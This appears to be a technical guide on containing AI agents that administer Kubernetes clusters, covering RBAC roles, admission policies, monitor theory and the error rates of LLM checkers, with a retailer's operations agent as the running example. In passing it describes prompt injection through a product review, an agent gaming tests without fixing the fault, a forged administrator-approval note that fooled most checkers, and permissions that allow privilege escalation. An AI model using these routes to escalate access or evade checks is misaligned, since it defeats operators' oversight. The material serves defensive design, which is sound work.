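# Infrastructure controls and model behaviour: which AI agent failures each can prevent

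## How an agent acts on a cluster, and who controls each step

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools repeatedly, with little or no human input between steps. A tool might be a web search, a database query or a command that restarts a server. Organisations often run agents on the same computing platforms as the rest of their software, and two teams usually look after the agents. The platform team manages the clusters (groups of machines that work together as one system), identities, networks and deployment rules. The machine learning (ML) team chooses, prompts, evaluates or trains the model and builds the software around it.

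The platform team and the ML team can each prevent some failures but have little power over others. The platform team works with infrastructure controls, which are restrictions that software outside the model enforces. These hold whatever the model outputs, unless someone has misconfigured or broken them. The ML team works mainly on model behaviour, meaning what the model tends to do with the access it has. Deciding which kind of remedy a failure needs requires knowing how a model's output leads to a change on a cluster. On Kubernetes, the most common platform of this type, this happens in well-defined stages.

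### Kubernetes, from containers to the API server

Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, is an open-source system for running software in containers across many machines. A container bundles a program with its own filesystem and share of processor time and memory, but all the containers on a machine share that machine's operating system. This makes containers lighter than virtual machines, which each carry a whole operating system, but also less isolated from one another. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, the smallest deployable unit is a pod, which consists of one or more containers that share storage and a network. Namespaces divide a cluster into named parts, so that a team can grant a permission in one part without granting it in the others.

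People and programs manage the cluster by sending requests to its API server. A request to change something usually edits a record of what should be running. Kubernetes' *Overview* gives the example of a Deployment, a record that describes one application, which specifies three copies. Kubernetes starts three, and if one fails, it starts a replacement without a new request. It carries out a mistaken record just as promptly, so if someone sets the number of copies to zero by mistake, Kubernetes runs none.

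The Kubernetes documentation on API access sets out the stages that a request goes through:

1. Authentication establishes who is asking. A program identifies itself with a service account, an identity that Kubernetes keeps for software.
2. Authorisation checks whether that identity may perform this operation on this kind of object. Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC), in which a role lists permitted operations and a binding gives the role to an identity.
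3. Admission policies inspect the content of a requested change, and can reject or modify it. They do not act on requests that only read.
4. The API server stores the change, and other parts of Kubernetes start to carry it out.

An audit log keeps a chronological record of requests to the API server. Network policies control which connections a pod may open or receive, including traffic that doesn't pass through the API server. A pod whose author names no service account gets the default one for its namespace. According to Kubernetes' *Security*, that account can do almost nothing until somebody grants it more permissions.

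### One action, from the alert to the customers

Suppose an online retailer runs its storefront, checkout and payment services in a namespace called "shop", and an operations agent manages them. The agent reads logs, restarts services and changes how many copies of each run. It runs in its own pod and has its own service account. The model runs on the servers of the company that developed it, and the agent reaches it over the internet.

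The pod contains the harness, the ordinary software around the model that supplies its prompt, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, describes the harness as a repeated cycle. In each cycle, the harness assembles a prompt, shortens the history if necessary, separates the model's text from its tool calls, applies permission rules, carries out the permitted actions, adds the results to the session and saves a record.

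The monitoring system raises an alert because checkout has become slow. The harness sends the model the alert, along with the agent's standing instructions and a description of its tools. The model returns some reasoning and a tool call, a structured request to read the checkout logs. Nothing has happened on the cluster yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the guide for customers who build on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness has to turn the tool call into a request to the API server, which checks the service account's role and returns the logs. No admission policy applies, because this is a read.

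The harness adds the logs to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model outputs reasoning that three copies of checkout cannot keep up with the evening's orders, and a tool call to raise the number to six. The harness sends the change to the API server, which authenticates the service account, confirms that its role allows the operation, runs the admission policies and stores the new number. Kubernetes compares that number with the three existing copies and starts three more. Within about a minute, customers are paying without delay.

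In a second case, checkout is slow because its database is overloaded, and the model misses hints of this in the logs. It again requests six copies. Each new copy opens more connections to the overloaded database, and soon customers cannot pay at all. The request has the same identity, operation, object and number of copies as before, so every check at the API server gives the same result, even though the diagnosis is now wrong.

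| Step | What the platform team can observe | What it can block | Who configures the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the harness | The alert and the connection that carries it | The connection | Platform team runs the monitoring; ML team decides which alerts start the agent |
| Harness sends the prompt | A connection to the model's developer; the text only if a gateway logs it | The connection as a whole | ML team writes the prompt; platform team allows the connection |
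| Model produces reasoning and a tool call | Nothing directly | Nothing | Developer trains the model; ML team chooses and prompts it |
| Harness checks and runs the tool call | Whatever the harness logs | Only requests that leave the pod | ML team |
| API server handles the request | The identity, operation and object, plus the content of a change | The request, by RBAC or, for a change, by admission policy | Platform team |
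| Kubernetes starts or stops copies | The pods and the resources they use | Growth beyond the namespace's quota | Platform team |
| Customers feel the effect | Response times and error rates | Nothing; it can only reverse the change | Both teams, through the alerts and limits they set |

The platform team has the least information about the middle of this path, where the agent decides what to do. Its audit log records that the shop agent's service account changed checkout from three copies to six, but not why. The reasons are in the prompts and the model's outputs, which only the harness handles in full, and records of these can be lost without anyone noticing. Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes a trial in which an engineer spent two weeks in January 2026 running agents on Kubernetes. His agents sent their traces, the step-by-step records of each run, to one port,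 but the collecting software used a different port and protocol, so the traces were lost. A filter in that software discarded other traces, and neither fault produced an error message.

The platform team can inspect even less of what some tools do. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that customer-defined tools run in the customer's own application, while Claude's web search runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. If the shop agent had web search, text from any website could enter its prompt, but the cluster's network records would show only the usual connection to Anthropic.

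The harness can also check actions itself. Liu places permission rules and human approvals at the point where the harness carries out a proposed action. The retailer could have the harness hold any change of more than two copies until an engineer approves it. This rule would apply whatever the model outputs, so it is an infrastructure control, even though the ML team writes it and the platform team may not know about it.

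### Three kinds of deployment

The shop agent administers a cluster. Other agents only run on one, as a workload. The retailer's customer-service agent would be an example: it answers questions and looks up orders in a database, and it never needs the Kubernetes API, so its service account can go without any role. Red Hat's article treats agents of this sort as ordinary network services, which need an identity, authorisation, encrypted connections and an audit trail like any others. In the trial, agents within one namespace could call each other, while the network layer cut off a test request from an unauthorised namespace before it reached them. (The article also calls service account tokens long-lived by default. Kubernetes has issued short-lived tokens that it replaces automatically since version 1.22, so the remark fits only older clusters.)

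RBAC and admission policies matter most for an agent that administers a cluster, where its mistakes affect services that other people depend on. Teams have been cautious about giving agents this power. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed the builders of 86 such systems. One interviewed team gave its operations agent read-only access and had it write bug reports for engineers to review. Another team's agent recommended actions, which engineers carried out. The shop agent has more authority than either because it makes its changes directly.

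An agent that runs code it wrote is harder to limit, because a program can attempt anything that its container and network allow. Kubernetes (2026), announcing a project called Agent Sandbox, described such agents as "isolated, stateful, singleton workloads". Each one needs a lasting identity and a private space for untrusted code, and may sit idle for hours before it resumes where it left off, whereas a conventional web service usually consists of interchangeable copies. The project gives each agent a sandbox, an isolated environment that separates its code from the host machine and from other workloads. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore without a preset plan, and that team did so only in a sandbox, with automated checks on the results.

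One agent can belong to more than one of these kinds. The shop agent already runs on the cluster it administers. Suppose the ML team adds a tool that lets the agent search large logs by running short scripts in its own pod. Kubernetes puts the service account's token inside that pod by default, so a script could send requests directly to the API server. Those requests would bypass the harness's approval rule, but RBAC and the admission policies would still apply.

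### Why an agent's access is hard to list in advance

Ordinary services also hold permissions and open connections, but an engineer can list these before the service starts. For example, a checkout service calls the payment service and the database because its code contains those calls. A reviewer can read the code, write a network policy that allows those two connections, and treat any other connection as a sign of a fault or an intruder.

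An agent's model chooses each next step during the task, based on text that may include logs, web pages or customers' messages. Liu contrasts this with a scripted workflow, in which developers write the sequence of steps into the code and call the model at fixed points. In a harness, developers write only the conditions under which the model may choose its own sequence. They can still list the tools, permissions and network addresses available to the agent, but not which of these an incident will require, in what order or with what values. The agent's access has to cover every task it might properly take on, so it is wider than any single task needs. For example, on the evening of the slow checkout, the shop agent could also have restarted the payment service.

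Red Hat's comparison with network services is right about which controls an agent needs but barely addresses this difficulty. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, does address it in a paper on agent standards. The paper calls for stricter operations because agents behave unpredictably, and recommends schemas, which are fixed formats that software uses to check each tool call. A schema can ensure that the number of copies is a whole number, but it can't ensure that six is the right number, because that depends on the state of the database.

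Teams can recover some predictability by giving the model less to decide. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used predefined workflows, and 68% of the surveyed systems took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Their data come from 2025 and partly from their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the shares as fixed estimates. If the retailer scripted its agent to read the logs, propose one change and wait, the platform team could list nearly everything the agent does, but an engineer would have to be awake to approve the change.

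### What each team can change

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. For the shop agent, the platform team controls most of the environment: the pod, the network, the service account and its role. The ML team builds the harness and decides which tools to offer. Who controls the model depends on who trained it.

An ML team that can retrain its model could collect incidents in which the agent misread a database problem, and train on them until the mistake became rarer. Anthropic does something similar for Claude in general, by constructing ambiguous situations in training and reinforcing pausing over assuming. Most ML teams that run agents cannot retrain their models, or do not. Of the 20 teams in the interviews by Pan and colleagues, 14 used models exactly as the developer supplied them, and 17 relied on closed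 models. Five did some fine-tuning on examples, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The teams said that training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. More than half of organisations do not train models at all, according to CNCF's *Kubernetes Fuels AI Growth Organizational Culture Remains the Decisive Factor* (2026).

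A team that buys its model can still switch to another one, test the agent on past incidents, remove a tool, cap the number of steps or require approval for certain calls. It can also rewrite the prompt, for example to tell the shop agent to check the database before it adds copies. The cap and the approval rule hold every time because they are code in the harness, while the prompt only makes the agent less likely to skip the check.

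The developer can also change the model's behaviour by replacing one version with another, even if neither of the retailer's teams has changed anything. The platform team would see no change in the pod, the role or the network policy. Pan and colleagues found teams whose prompts and tests fitted one model so closely that a newer one broke the agent. These teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

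The two teams may not know each other's tools, either. CNCF (2025), reporting a survey with the research firm SlashData, classed only 41% of professional AI developers as cloud native, meaning they work with platforms like Kubernetes. About 30% used machine-learning services that manage the infrastructure for them. The shop agent's prompt and the role attached to its service account may be written by two people who have never read each other's work.

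## Deciding whether an infrastructure control can stop a failure

The API server accepted both of the shop agent's requests for six copies of checkout, the right one and the wrong one, because they were identical. If the agent had tried to delete the payment service, a role without the delete permission would have stopped it every time. In the 1970s, computer scientists began to study the difference between these two cases. Their results apply to agents with some changes, and they lead to four questions a team can ask about any failure before deciding where to fix it.

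### Monitors, least privilege and two old problems

Security engineers call a component such as the API server a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a trusted component that nothing can bypass, which handles security-relevant events and aborts any that violate a policy. The API server fits this definition for changes to the cluster's records, but not for a query that the shop agent sends straight to the orders database, so the database needs its own permissions.

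A monitor also needs a policy, and the usual starting point is least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the design principle that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The principle suits agents well because nobody has to know why the model went wrong. A role that cannot delete databases protects the retailer both from a model that misread the logs and from a thief who stole the agent's token.

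Least privilege helps less when the task itself needs the dangerous access. In 1973 Butler Lampson described one version of this difficulty, the confinement problem. Saltzer and Schroeder define confinement as letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. Lampson pointed out that a program can leak information through channels that exist for other purposes, such as the bill for its services or the load it puts on the machine. An agent that reads customer records and also searches the web can leak those records through its search queries. A network policy that allows the searches also allows a query containing a customer's address.

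Norm Hardy named another version, the confused deputy, in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to write its debugging output to the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The retailer's customer-service agent is in the same position when a customer asks about somebody else's order, because the database checks the agent's identity and the agent may read every order.

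### Which policies a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a monitor can enforce. He considered every mechanism that watches the steps of a running program and halts it before a forbidden step. Such a mechanism has information only about the run so far, not about later steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

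To state this exactly, write Γ for the set of runs that a rule allows, σ for a run, and σ[..i] for its first i steps. The rule is a safety property if it meets this condition:

If σ is not in Γ, then for some i, no continuation of σ[..i] is in Γ.

Every run that breaks the rule does so by a specific step, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation, so the monitor has to halt the program before that step.

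Schneider's example of an enforceable rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the program has read a file. After the first read, it halts the program at any attempt to send. A retailer could similarly forbid connections outside the cluster after an agent has read the customer table. RBAC alone could not enforce this, because it checks each request without reference to earlier ones. Li and colleagues built their monitor, VIGIL, for rules of this kind. In one run they examined, an agent processing dashcam video broke such a rule by passing an estimate of the camera's motion to the next tool without validating it, although each call was permissible on its own.

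Schneider's example of a rule that a monitor can't enforce is that a customer who pays will receive the service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. The service could still arrive however long the customer has waited, so there is no step at which to halt the run. "When checkout fails, the agent repairs it" is the same type of rule, and no control at the API server can produce a request that the model never made.

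Preventing leaks is outside the enforceable class for a different reason. Whether a search query reveals a customer's address depends on whether the query would have been different if the address had been different. A monitor observes only one run, so it cannot make that comparison. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no searches after the agent reads customer records, which prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless searches. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one, and that in the extreme case the monitor forbids everything.

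Some safety properties are unenforceable too. The rule "No customer waits longer than 30 seconds" is broken at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent this because it cannot stop time from passing.

Enforcing a safety property also takes more than a correct rule. Schneider assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step, can stop the program, and is protected from tampering by the program. Each assumption can fail on a cluster. VIGIL records tool calls, so it misses whatever happens inside a script that an agent runs. The API server can refuse a request, but the agent keeps running and may try something else. An agent whose role lets it edit admission policies could switch off the rule that restrains it.

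The limit on what monitors can enforce is more robust than these guarantees, because Schneider's proof assumes nothing about how the program chooses its steps. The limit therefore applies to a language model as much as to a compiler. Schneider also showed that monitors working in tandem enforce all their rules together, so adding an admission policy doesn't weaken RBAC.

### What changes for agents

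In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) identifies four problems that agents pose for the older theory. Some rules need a judgement that may be wrong, some effects are irreversible, tool calls can carry unlimited data, and untrusted text can influence what the agent tries to do. He illustrates the first with an assistant that sends email and moves money. Ordinary code can check exactly whether a transfer would exceed a daily cap, or whether the user has revoked the assistant's access. But a rule against emailing personal information to strangers requires a judgement about what counts as personal information.

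Where exact checks exist, Ray proves a result similar to Schneider's. A gate that approves or refuses each call before it runs can enforce a rule without ever blocking a compliant run if and only if the rule is a safety property that the gate's memory can track. His counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. Earlier theorists had shown that a monitor could enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrived. A gate in front of an irreversible payment cannot enforce it, because paying first and confirming later is compliant. The gate has to let the payment through, and it cannot force the confirmation afterward.

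The retailer could get around this by requiring the confirmation before the payment. That requirement is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. But requiring this changes the order of the work, which some tasks will not allow.

Ray also shows that if a rule language is expressive enough, no program can determine in general whether a given rule will ever block anything. Spending caps and revocation rules can be written in a simpler language that does allow a program to check this. This is a reason to keep rules simple even when the software allows complex ones.

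Rules about an agent's reasons are even harder to enforce. Suppose the retailer wanted a control that allowed six copies of checkout only if the agent had diagnosed the problem correctly. Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that no control at the point of execution can do this. Faramesh, a system from Fatmi's company, converts each proposed action into a standard form before checking it. The form records who is acting, on what and with which values, but leaves out the prompt and the model's reasoning. The same action under the same policy and system state therefore always gets the same answer. But two different intentions can lead to the same form, and the checker then cannot approve one and reject the other.

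The argument is valid, but it proves less than Fatmi's word "undecidable" suggests. An undecidable problem is usually one that no program can solve in general, even with complete information about each case. Here the information is missing because the designer chose to discard it. A checker that also read the prompt and the logs might separate the good diagnosis from the bad one, though it would sometimes be wrong. Fatmi rules it out because it would make decisions less repeatable. He also gives the example of a notice about one transaction and a bulk mailing, which can use identical calls to send email. But a count of the messages sent in the past hour would separate most of these cases, and Faramesh allows such counts in the system state.

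Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, state this condition more generally. A guard can accept exactly the acceptable cases if and only if situations it cannot distinguish always call for the same decision. If the retailer's guard checks only the request, the two evenings break this condition, since six copies was right on one and wrong on the other. If the guard can also read the number of open database connections, it can treat the two evenings differently. So whether the platform can stop a failure depends partly on what information somebody has connected to the check. The theorem holds only relative to a supplied list of possible situations, which will probably be incomplete for an agent that handles live incidents.

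Ray measured how much context can help. He took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, and made two versions of each. The action and the wording of the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from text returned by a tool in the other. A checker given only the action could therefore only score 50%. When the checkers were also given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 96.7% of pairs (counting ties as half). A model with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance. The setup is close to Hardy's compiler problem, and the result suggests that a capable checker can use information about where an instruction came from. However, Ray's test stated the source explicitly, which an agent's real history may not do.

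Other designers record the user's intention in a structured form and check each action against that record. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a scheme in which an authorised issuer creates the record, and each action must have all its values fixed and fall within the record's scope and time window. According to the paper, a match does not show that the record captures what the person asked for. If an engineer asks the shop agent to make checkout fast again, and the record permits three to eight copies, six copies will match on both evenings. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects to the term "verified" for this reason, and criticises Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google. Even when software can confirm that an action follows the rules, it can only estimate whether the user wanted it.

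### Four questions about a failure

These results give a team four things to ask:

1. Does the harm pass through an interface that the platform controls? A monitor cannot block what it never handles. The Kubernetes API, the network and the database all count as interfaces, and so does the point where the harness runs tool calls.
2. Can a control tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, using only the request and the state of the system? If it can, an exact rule will block the harmful ones and leave the rest alone.
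3. Can the team remove the access without losing the task? If it can, the control doesn't need to tell requests apart.
4. Can anyone undo the effect? The answer determines how much a mistake costs before somebody notices it.

The platform can prevent harm that passes through a controlled interface if a control can distinguish the harmful requests or the team can remove the access. When neither is possible, the platform can only limit the damage. If the harm never reaches a controlled interface, prevention depends on the model. Fast detection and a rollback may be enough for a reversible mistake. When a mistake would be irreversible, the retailer can require a person to approve the call before it runs, or it can keep the task away from the agent.

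The table applies the questions to ten failures at the retailer. "Both" means that infrastructure can prevent one part of the failure and the rest depends on the model.

| Failure | Controlled interface? | Distinguishable? | Access removable? | Reversible? | Where the remedy lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script in the agent's pod sends the payment provider's key to an outside address | Yes, the network | Partly; encoding can disguise the key | Yes; a separate proxy can hold the key | The retailer can replace the key but not reverse its use | Infrastructure |
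| The agent deletes the orders database | Yes | Yes; this agent never needs to delete it | Yes | Only from a backup that the agent cannot reach | Infrastructure |
| The agent asks for 400 copies of checkout | Yes | Yes, by the number | Yes, with a cap | Yes, apart from the bill | Infrastructure |
| The agent changes another team's service while looking for a fault | Yes | Yes, if namespaces match the authorised scope | Yes | Usually | Infrastructure |
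| The agent restarts the payment service when it should not | Yes | No | No; restarts are part of the job | Mostly, but some payments fail | Model behaviour |
| The agent ignores a warning that a disk is filling up | No; it makes no request | There is nothing to inspect | No | Only if somebody notices in time | Model behaviour |
| The customer-service agent promises 60 days for returns when the policy is 30 | Only as text | Not without judging its meaning | No; answering is the task | Partly; the customer may have relied on it | Model behaviour |
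| The agent puts a customer's address in a web search | Only if searches go through the retailer's gateway | Rarely | Sometimes, by dropping either the search tool or the records | No | Both |
| Instructions hidden in a product review lead the agent to send out order data | The sending does, but not the decision to obey | Sometimes | Partly, by limiting where the agent can send data | No | Both |
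| A coding agent makes a failing test pass without fixing the fault | Yes, where the test files are | An edited test is; code written only to pass is not | Yes, for the test files | Yes, from the version history | Both |

Several of these answers depend on the agent's job. The deleted database is an easy case because the shop agent never has a good reason to delete it. Another agent might clear out old test databases every night, and its control would need a reliable way to tell test databases from production ones. If the only difference were a name that somebody typed by hand, the answer would have to change.

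The platform can also prevent some wrong restarts. The retailer could give the check access to the number of payments in progress and have it refuse restarts when that number is high. This would prevent restarts that are wrong because too many payments are in progress, but not a restart that happens because the agent blamed the wrong service. The ignored disk warning is a case of Schneider's unenforceable repair rule. A timer can limit the harm by calling an engineer if the disk is still filling after ten minutes, but it doesn't make the agent act.

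Preventing an agent from cheating on tests takes both infrastructure controls and good model behaviour, because the agent can cheat in more than one way. Making the test files read-only stops the agent from editing them. The agent could still write code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers, and the platform would register this as an ordinary file change. Hiding some tests from the agent catches some of this cheating but not all of it, so the retailer also needs an agent that tries to fix the fault.

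The platform can't control whether the model follows instructions injected into the review, but it can restrict which addresses the agent can send data to. If the agent has to email customers, it will still be able to send data to some addresses.

### When the control is a checker that makes mistakes

Where no exact rule exists, a team can put a checker in front of the tool calls, often a second language model that reads each proposed call and estimates whether it is harmful. Like an infrastructure control, the checker runs outside the agent and can block a call, but it will sometimes be wrong. Its usefulness depends heavily on how rare harmful calls are.

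Suppose the retailer's agents make 10,000 calls a day and 5 of them are harmful. The checker detects 90% of harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

| Result in an average day | Calculation | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls that it flags | 5 × 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Harmless calls that it flags | 9,995 × 0.01 | about 100 |
| All alerts | 4.5 + 100 | about 104 |
| Harmful calls that it misses | 5 × 0.10 | 0.5 |

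The checker raises about 104 alerts a day, of which 4 or 5 are real, and it misses one harmful call every two days. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take an engineer almost nine hours a day. If the checker blocked calls automatically, about 100 legitimate ones would fail each day.

Better detection does little to reduce the engineer's workload. At 99% detection, the engineer would get about 105 alerts a day, 5 of them real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, leaving 14 or 15 alerts a day, nearly a third of them real. But adjusting the same checker to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more harmful calls. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that, for a given body of information, each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. No combination of checkers can get below that limit if they all use the same information.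 Adding a second model that reads the same text may bring a poor checker closer to the limit, but the team can lower the limit only by supplying new information, such as the load on the database.

Ray also ran an agent on tasks that contained attacks, 949 times with each gate and 949 times without one. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a separate set of paired runs with the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. The models were small and the agent completed few tasks even without a gate, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's best systems. The five attacks that succeeded only with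 the gate are still a good reason to test a checker with the agent running as well as on recorded calls.

The share of a checker's alarms that are real depends on how common violations are, and researchers generally pick test runs that contain many. In 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were real. At the retailer, where one call in 2,000 is harmful, a checker with the same error rates would produce mostly false alarms.

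The 90% detection rate also depends on nobody trying to fool the checker. Ray tested 11 checkers by adding a short note to the text they read. The note claimed an administrator's approval, and eight of the checkers then missed 20 to 60 percentage points more of the violations.

If the checker misses one call every two days, that may be tolerable when the worst outcome is an unnecessary restart, but not when the call could delete the only copy of the orders. The retailer should therefore remove the agent's delete permission first, and use the checker for actions the agent needs and an engineer can reverse.

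## Setting an agent's permissions and admission rules

The platform team can set up the rest of the shop agent's access in a fixed order: a separate identity, short-lived credentials, read-only permissions, a few named write operations, and then admission rules on the content of changes. Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, an admission rule can be applied specifically to the agent's requests only if the agent has its own identity.

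### A separate identity

When an engineer starts an agent on a laptop, it usually runs with that engineer's identity. The process typically inherits its user's access, which often includes the file system and the credentials in memory (Ableidinger, *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, 2026). If the agent then changes the cluster, the change appears in the audit log under the engineer's name. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes a team that avoids this by deploying each agent separately, with its own identity, resource limits and restart policy.

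The retailer creates a service account called "shop-agent" in a new namespace called "agents", separate from the services in "shop". Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can create pods in a namespace can run them as any service account there. If the agent's account were in "shop", everyone who deploys the storefront could run pods as that account.

If a support worker who isn't allowed to restart the payment service asks the agent to do it, and the agent does so with its own permissions, the agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends that the agent present the user's authority along with its own, so that a tool allows only what both of them may do. This would block the support worker's request, but it doesn't help when an alert triggers the agent, because there is no user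 whose permissions could narrow the agent's.

### Credentials that expire

A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or somebody revokes it. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends short-lived tokens that only one service accepts, and no token in pods that don't call the Kubernetes API.

InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a team whose agent diagnoses faults across networks, databases and applications, so a single container holds keys to four or five systems. The team runs each investigation as a separate Kubernetes Job, a workload that ends when its task does. Its sample configuration stops a Job after 15 minutes. The agent gets its credentials from HashiCorp Vault, a store for secrets, and they become invalid when the Job completes. All investigations share one Vault identity because the team thought separate ones would be too much work. The team now says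 it would use separate identities from the first day, since engineers need to know after an incident which investigation used which credential.

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes giving the agent no standing credentials, so that it can only submit proposed changes. A policy service checks each proposal against evidence about the system and signs a certificate for it. A separate broker then verifies the certificate and makes the change with its own credentials. The paper reports testing a prototype on 500 labelled proposals in 2,500 admission attempts, and describes the measurements as preliminary. The design needs the broker to be the only route to the infrastructure, which is hard to arrange where engineers keep their own administrative access.

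Expiry protects the retailer mainly against theft. An agent that misreads a situation can do its damage well within 15 minutes.

### Read access, and what to leave out

The agent's first role lets it look at the services in "shop" and change nothing:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: shop-agent
  namespace: shop
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
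  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

A binding in "shop" then gives this role to the service account in "agents". The role names each type of object because a wildcard would also cover types added to the cluster later.

This list needs care, even though its verbs look harmless, because reads bypass admission control, according to Kubernetes. RBAC is therefore the only control at the API server on what the agent may read, and it works by resource type and name. It can allow access to the checkout logs, but it can't hold back the lines that contain customers' addresses. Podala Narasimha has the tool that fetches the logs remove keys and personal data before the model receives the text.

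Some permissions also let an agent obtain others. Podala Narasimha leaves secrets, token creation, commands inside pods and RBAC objects out of every agent's role, and the Kubernetes guidance lists several more such permissions.

| Permission | How it leads to wider access |
|---|---|
| Read or list secrets | Secrets hold passwords and keys for other systems; a list returns their contents as well as their names |
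| Create service account tokens | The agent can issue itself a token for a more powerful account |
| Run commands inside pods | A command can use that pod's files, connections and service account |
| Write roles and bindings | With the special "escalate" or "bind" verbs, the agent can grant rights it does not have |
| Create pods or Deployments | A new pod can mount the namespace's secrets and run as any service account there |
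| Impersonate other users | The agent's requests gain those users' rights |
| Use the proxy to a machine's node agent, even with "get" alone | It allows commands in every pod on the machine and bypasses both admission control and the audit log |
| Change a namespace's labels | Labels can determine which pod security and network rules apply |

Kubernetes normally stops anyone from creating a role with more rights than they have themselves. The "escalate" and "bind" verbs matter because they let an agent get around this limit. Even without them, an agent that can create role bindings could give its own access to another program.

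### Restarting a service without replacing its software

Once the read-only agent has proved useful, the retailer adds two write operations to the role, limited to named services:

```yaml
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["storefront", "checkout", "payment"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  resourceNames: ["storefront", "checkout"]
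  verbs: ["get", "update", "patch"]
```

Kubernetes has no separate permission for a restart. The usual restart command writes the current time into a Deployment's pod template, the part that describes the pods it should run. Kubernetes treats this as a new version and gradually replaces the pods. The agent therefore needs permission to patch the Deployment, which also lets it change almost any other part of the Deployment.

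The most obvious danger is that an agent allowed to restart checkout can also replace its container image, the packaged program that each pod runs. The agent can also add a secret to the pods or run them under another service account, so the patch permission restores much of the access that the table leaves out. RBAC cannot allow the restart and block these other changes, because they are all patches to the Deployment called checkout. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* describes this lack of detail in RBAC as a gap that admission control fills.

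A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a type of admission policy built into the API server, can compare the record before and after the change:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: shop-agent-restart-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
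      resources: ["deployments"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-the-agent
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:agents:shop-agent'
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec
    message: "the agent may restart a service, not change what it runs"
```

The match condition limits the policy to the agent, so engineers can still deploy new versions. The last expression requires the description of the containers to stay the same, including their images, secrets and service account. A restart passes because it adds a timestamp to the template's metadata, which the rule doesn't compare. This also lets the agent change the labels and other notes in that metadata, which network policies and some add-ons use. A stricter rule would allow only the timestamp to change.

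The policy has no effect until the platform team binds it. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains that a binding can deny a request, warn the client or record the violation in the audit log. The retailer could record violations for a week to find out which legitimate requests the rule would refuse, then switch to denial. The "Fail" setting makes the API server reject a request if the rule itself produces an error.

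The retailer could also avoid patches by letting the agent delete pods. Kubernetes replaces a deleted pod from the existing template, so the agent can restart it without being able to change the image. The InfoQ team's sample permissions for its remediation stage include deleting pods, but they also include patching pods, which would again allow an image change. An agent that may delete pods can also delete all the copies of checkout at once, whereas the restart command replaces them gradually.

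### Limiting the number of copies

The retailer also wants to keep each service between 2 and 20 copies. This rule is easy to get wrong because Kubernetes offers two ways to change the number. A client can edit the Deployment, or it can edit the Deployment's "scale" subresource, a separate object that contains little besides the number of copies. The standard scaling command uses the subresource, so a policy that names only Deployments does not run on those requests.

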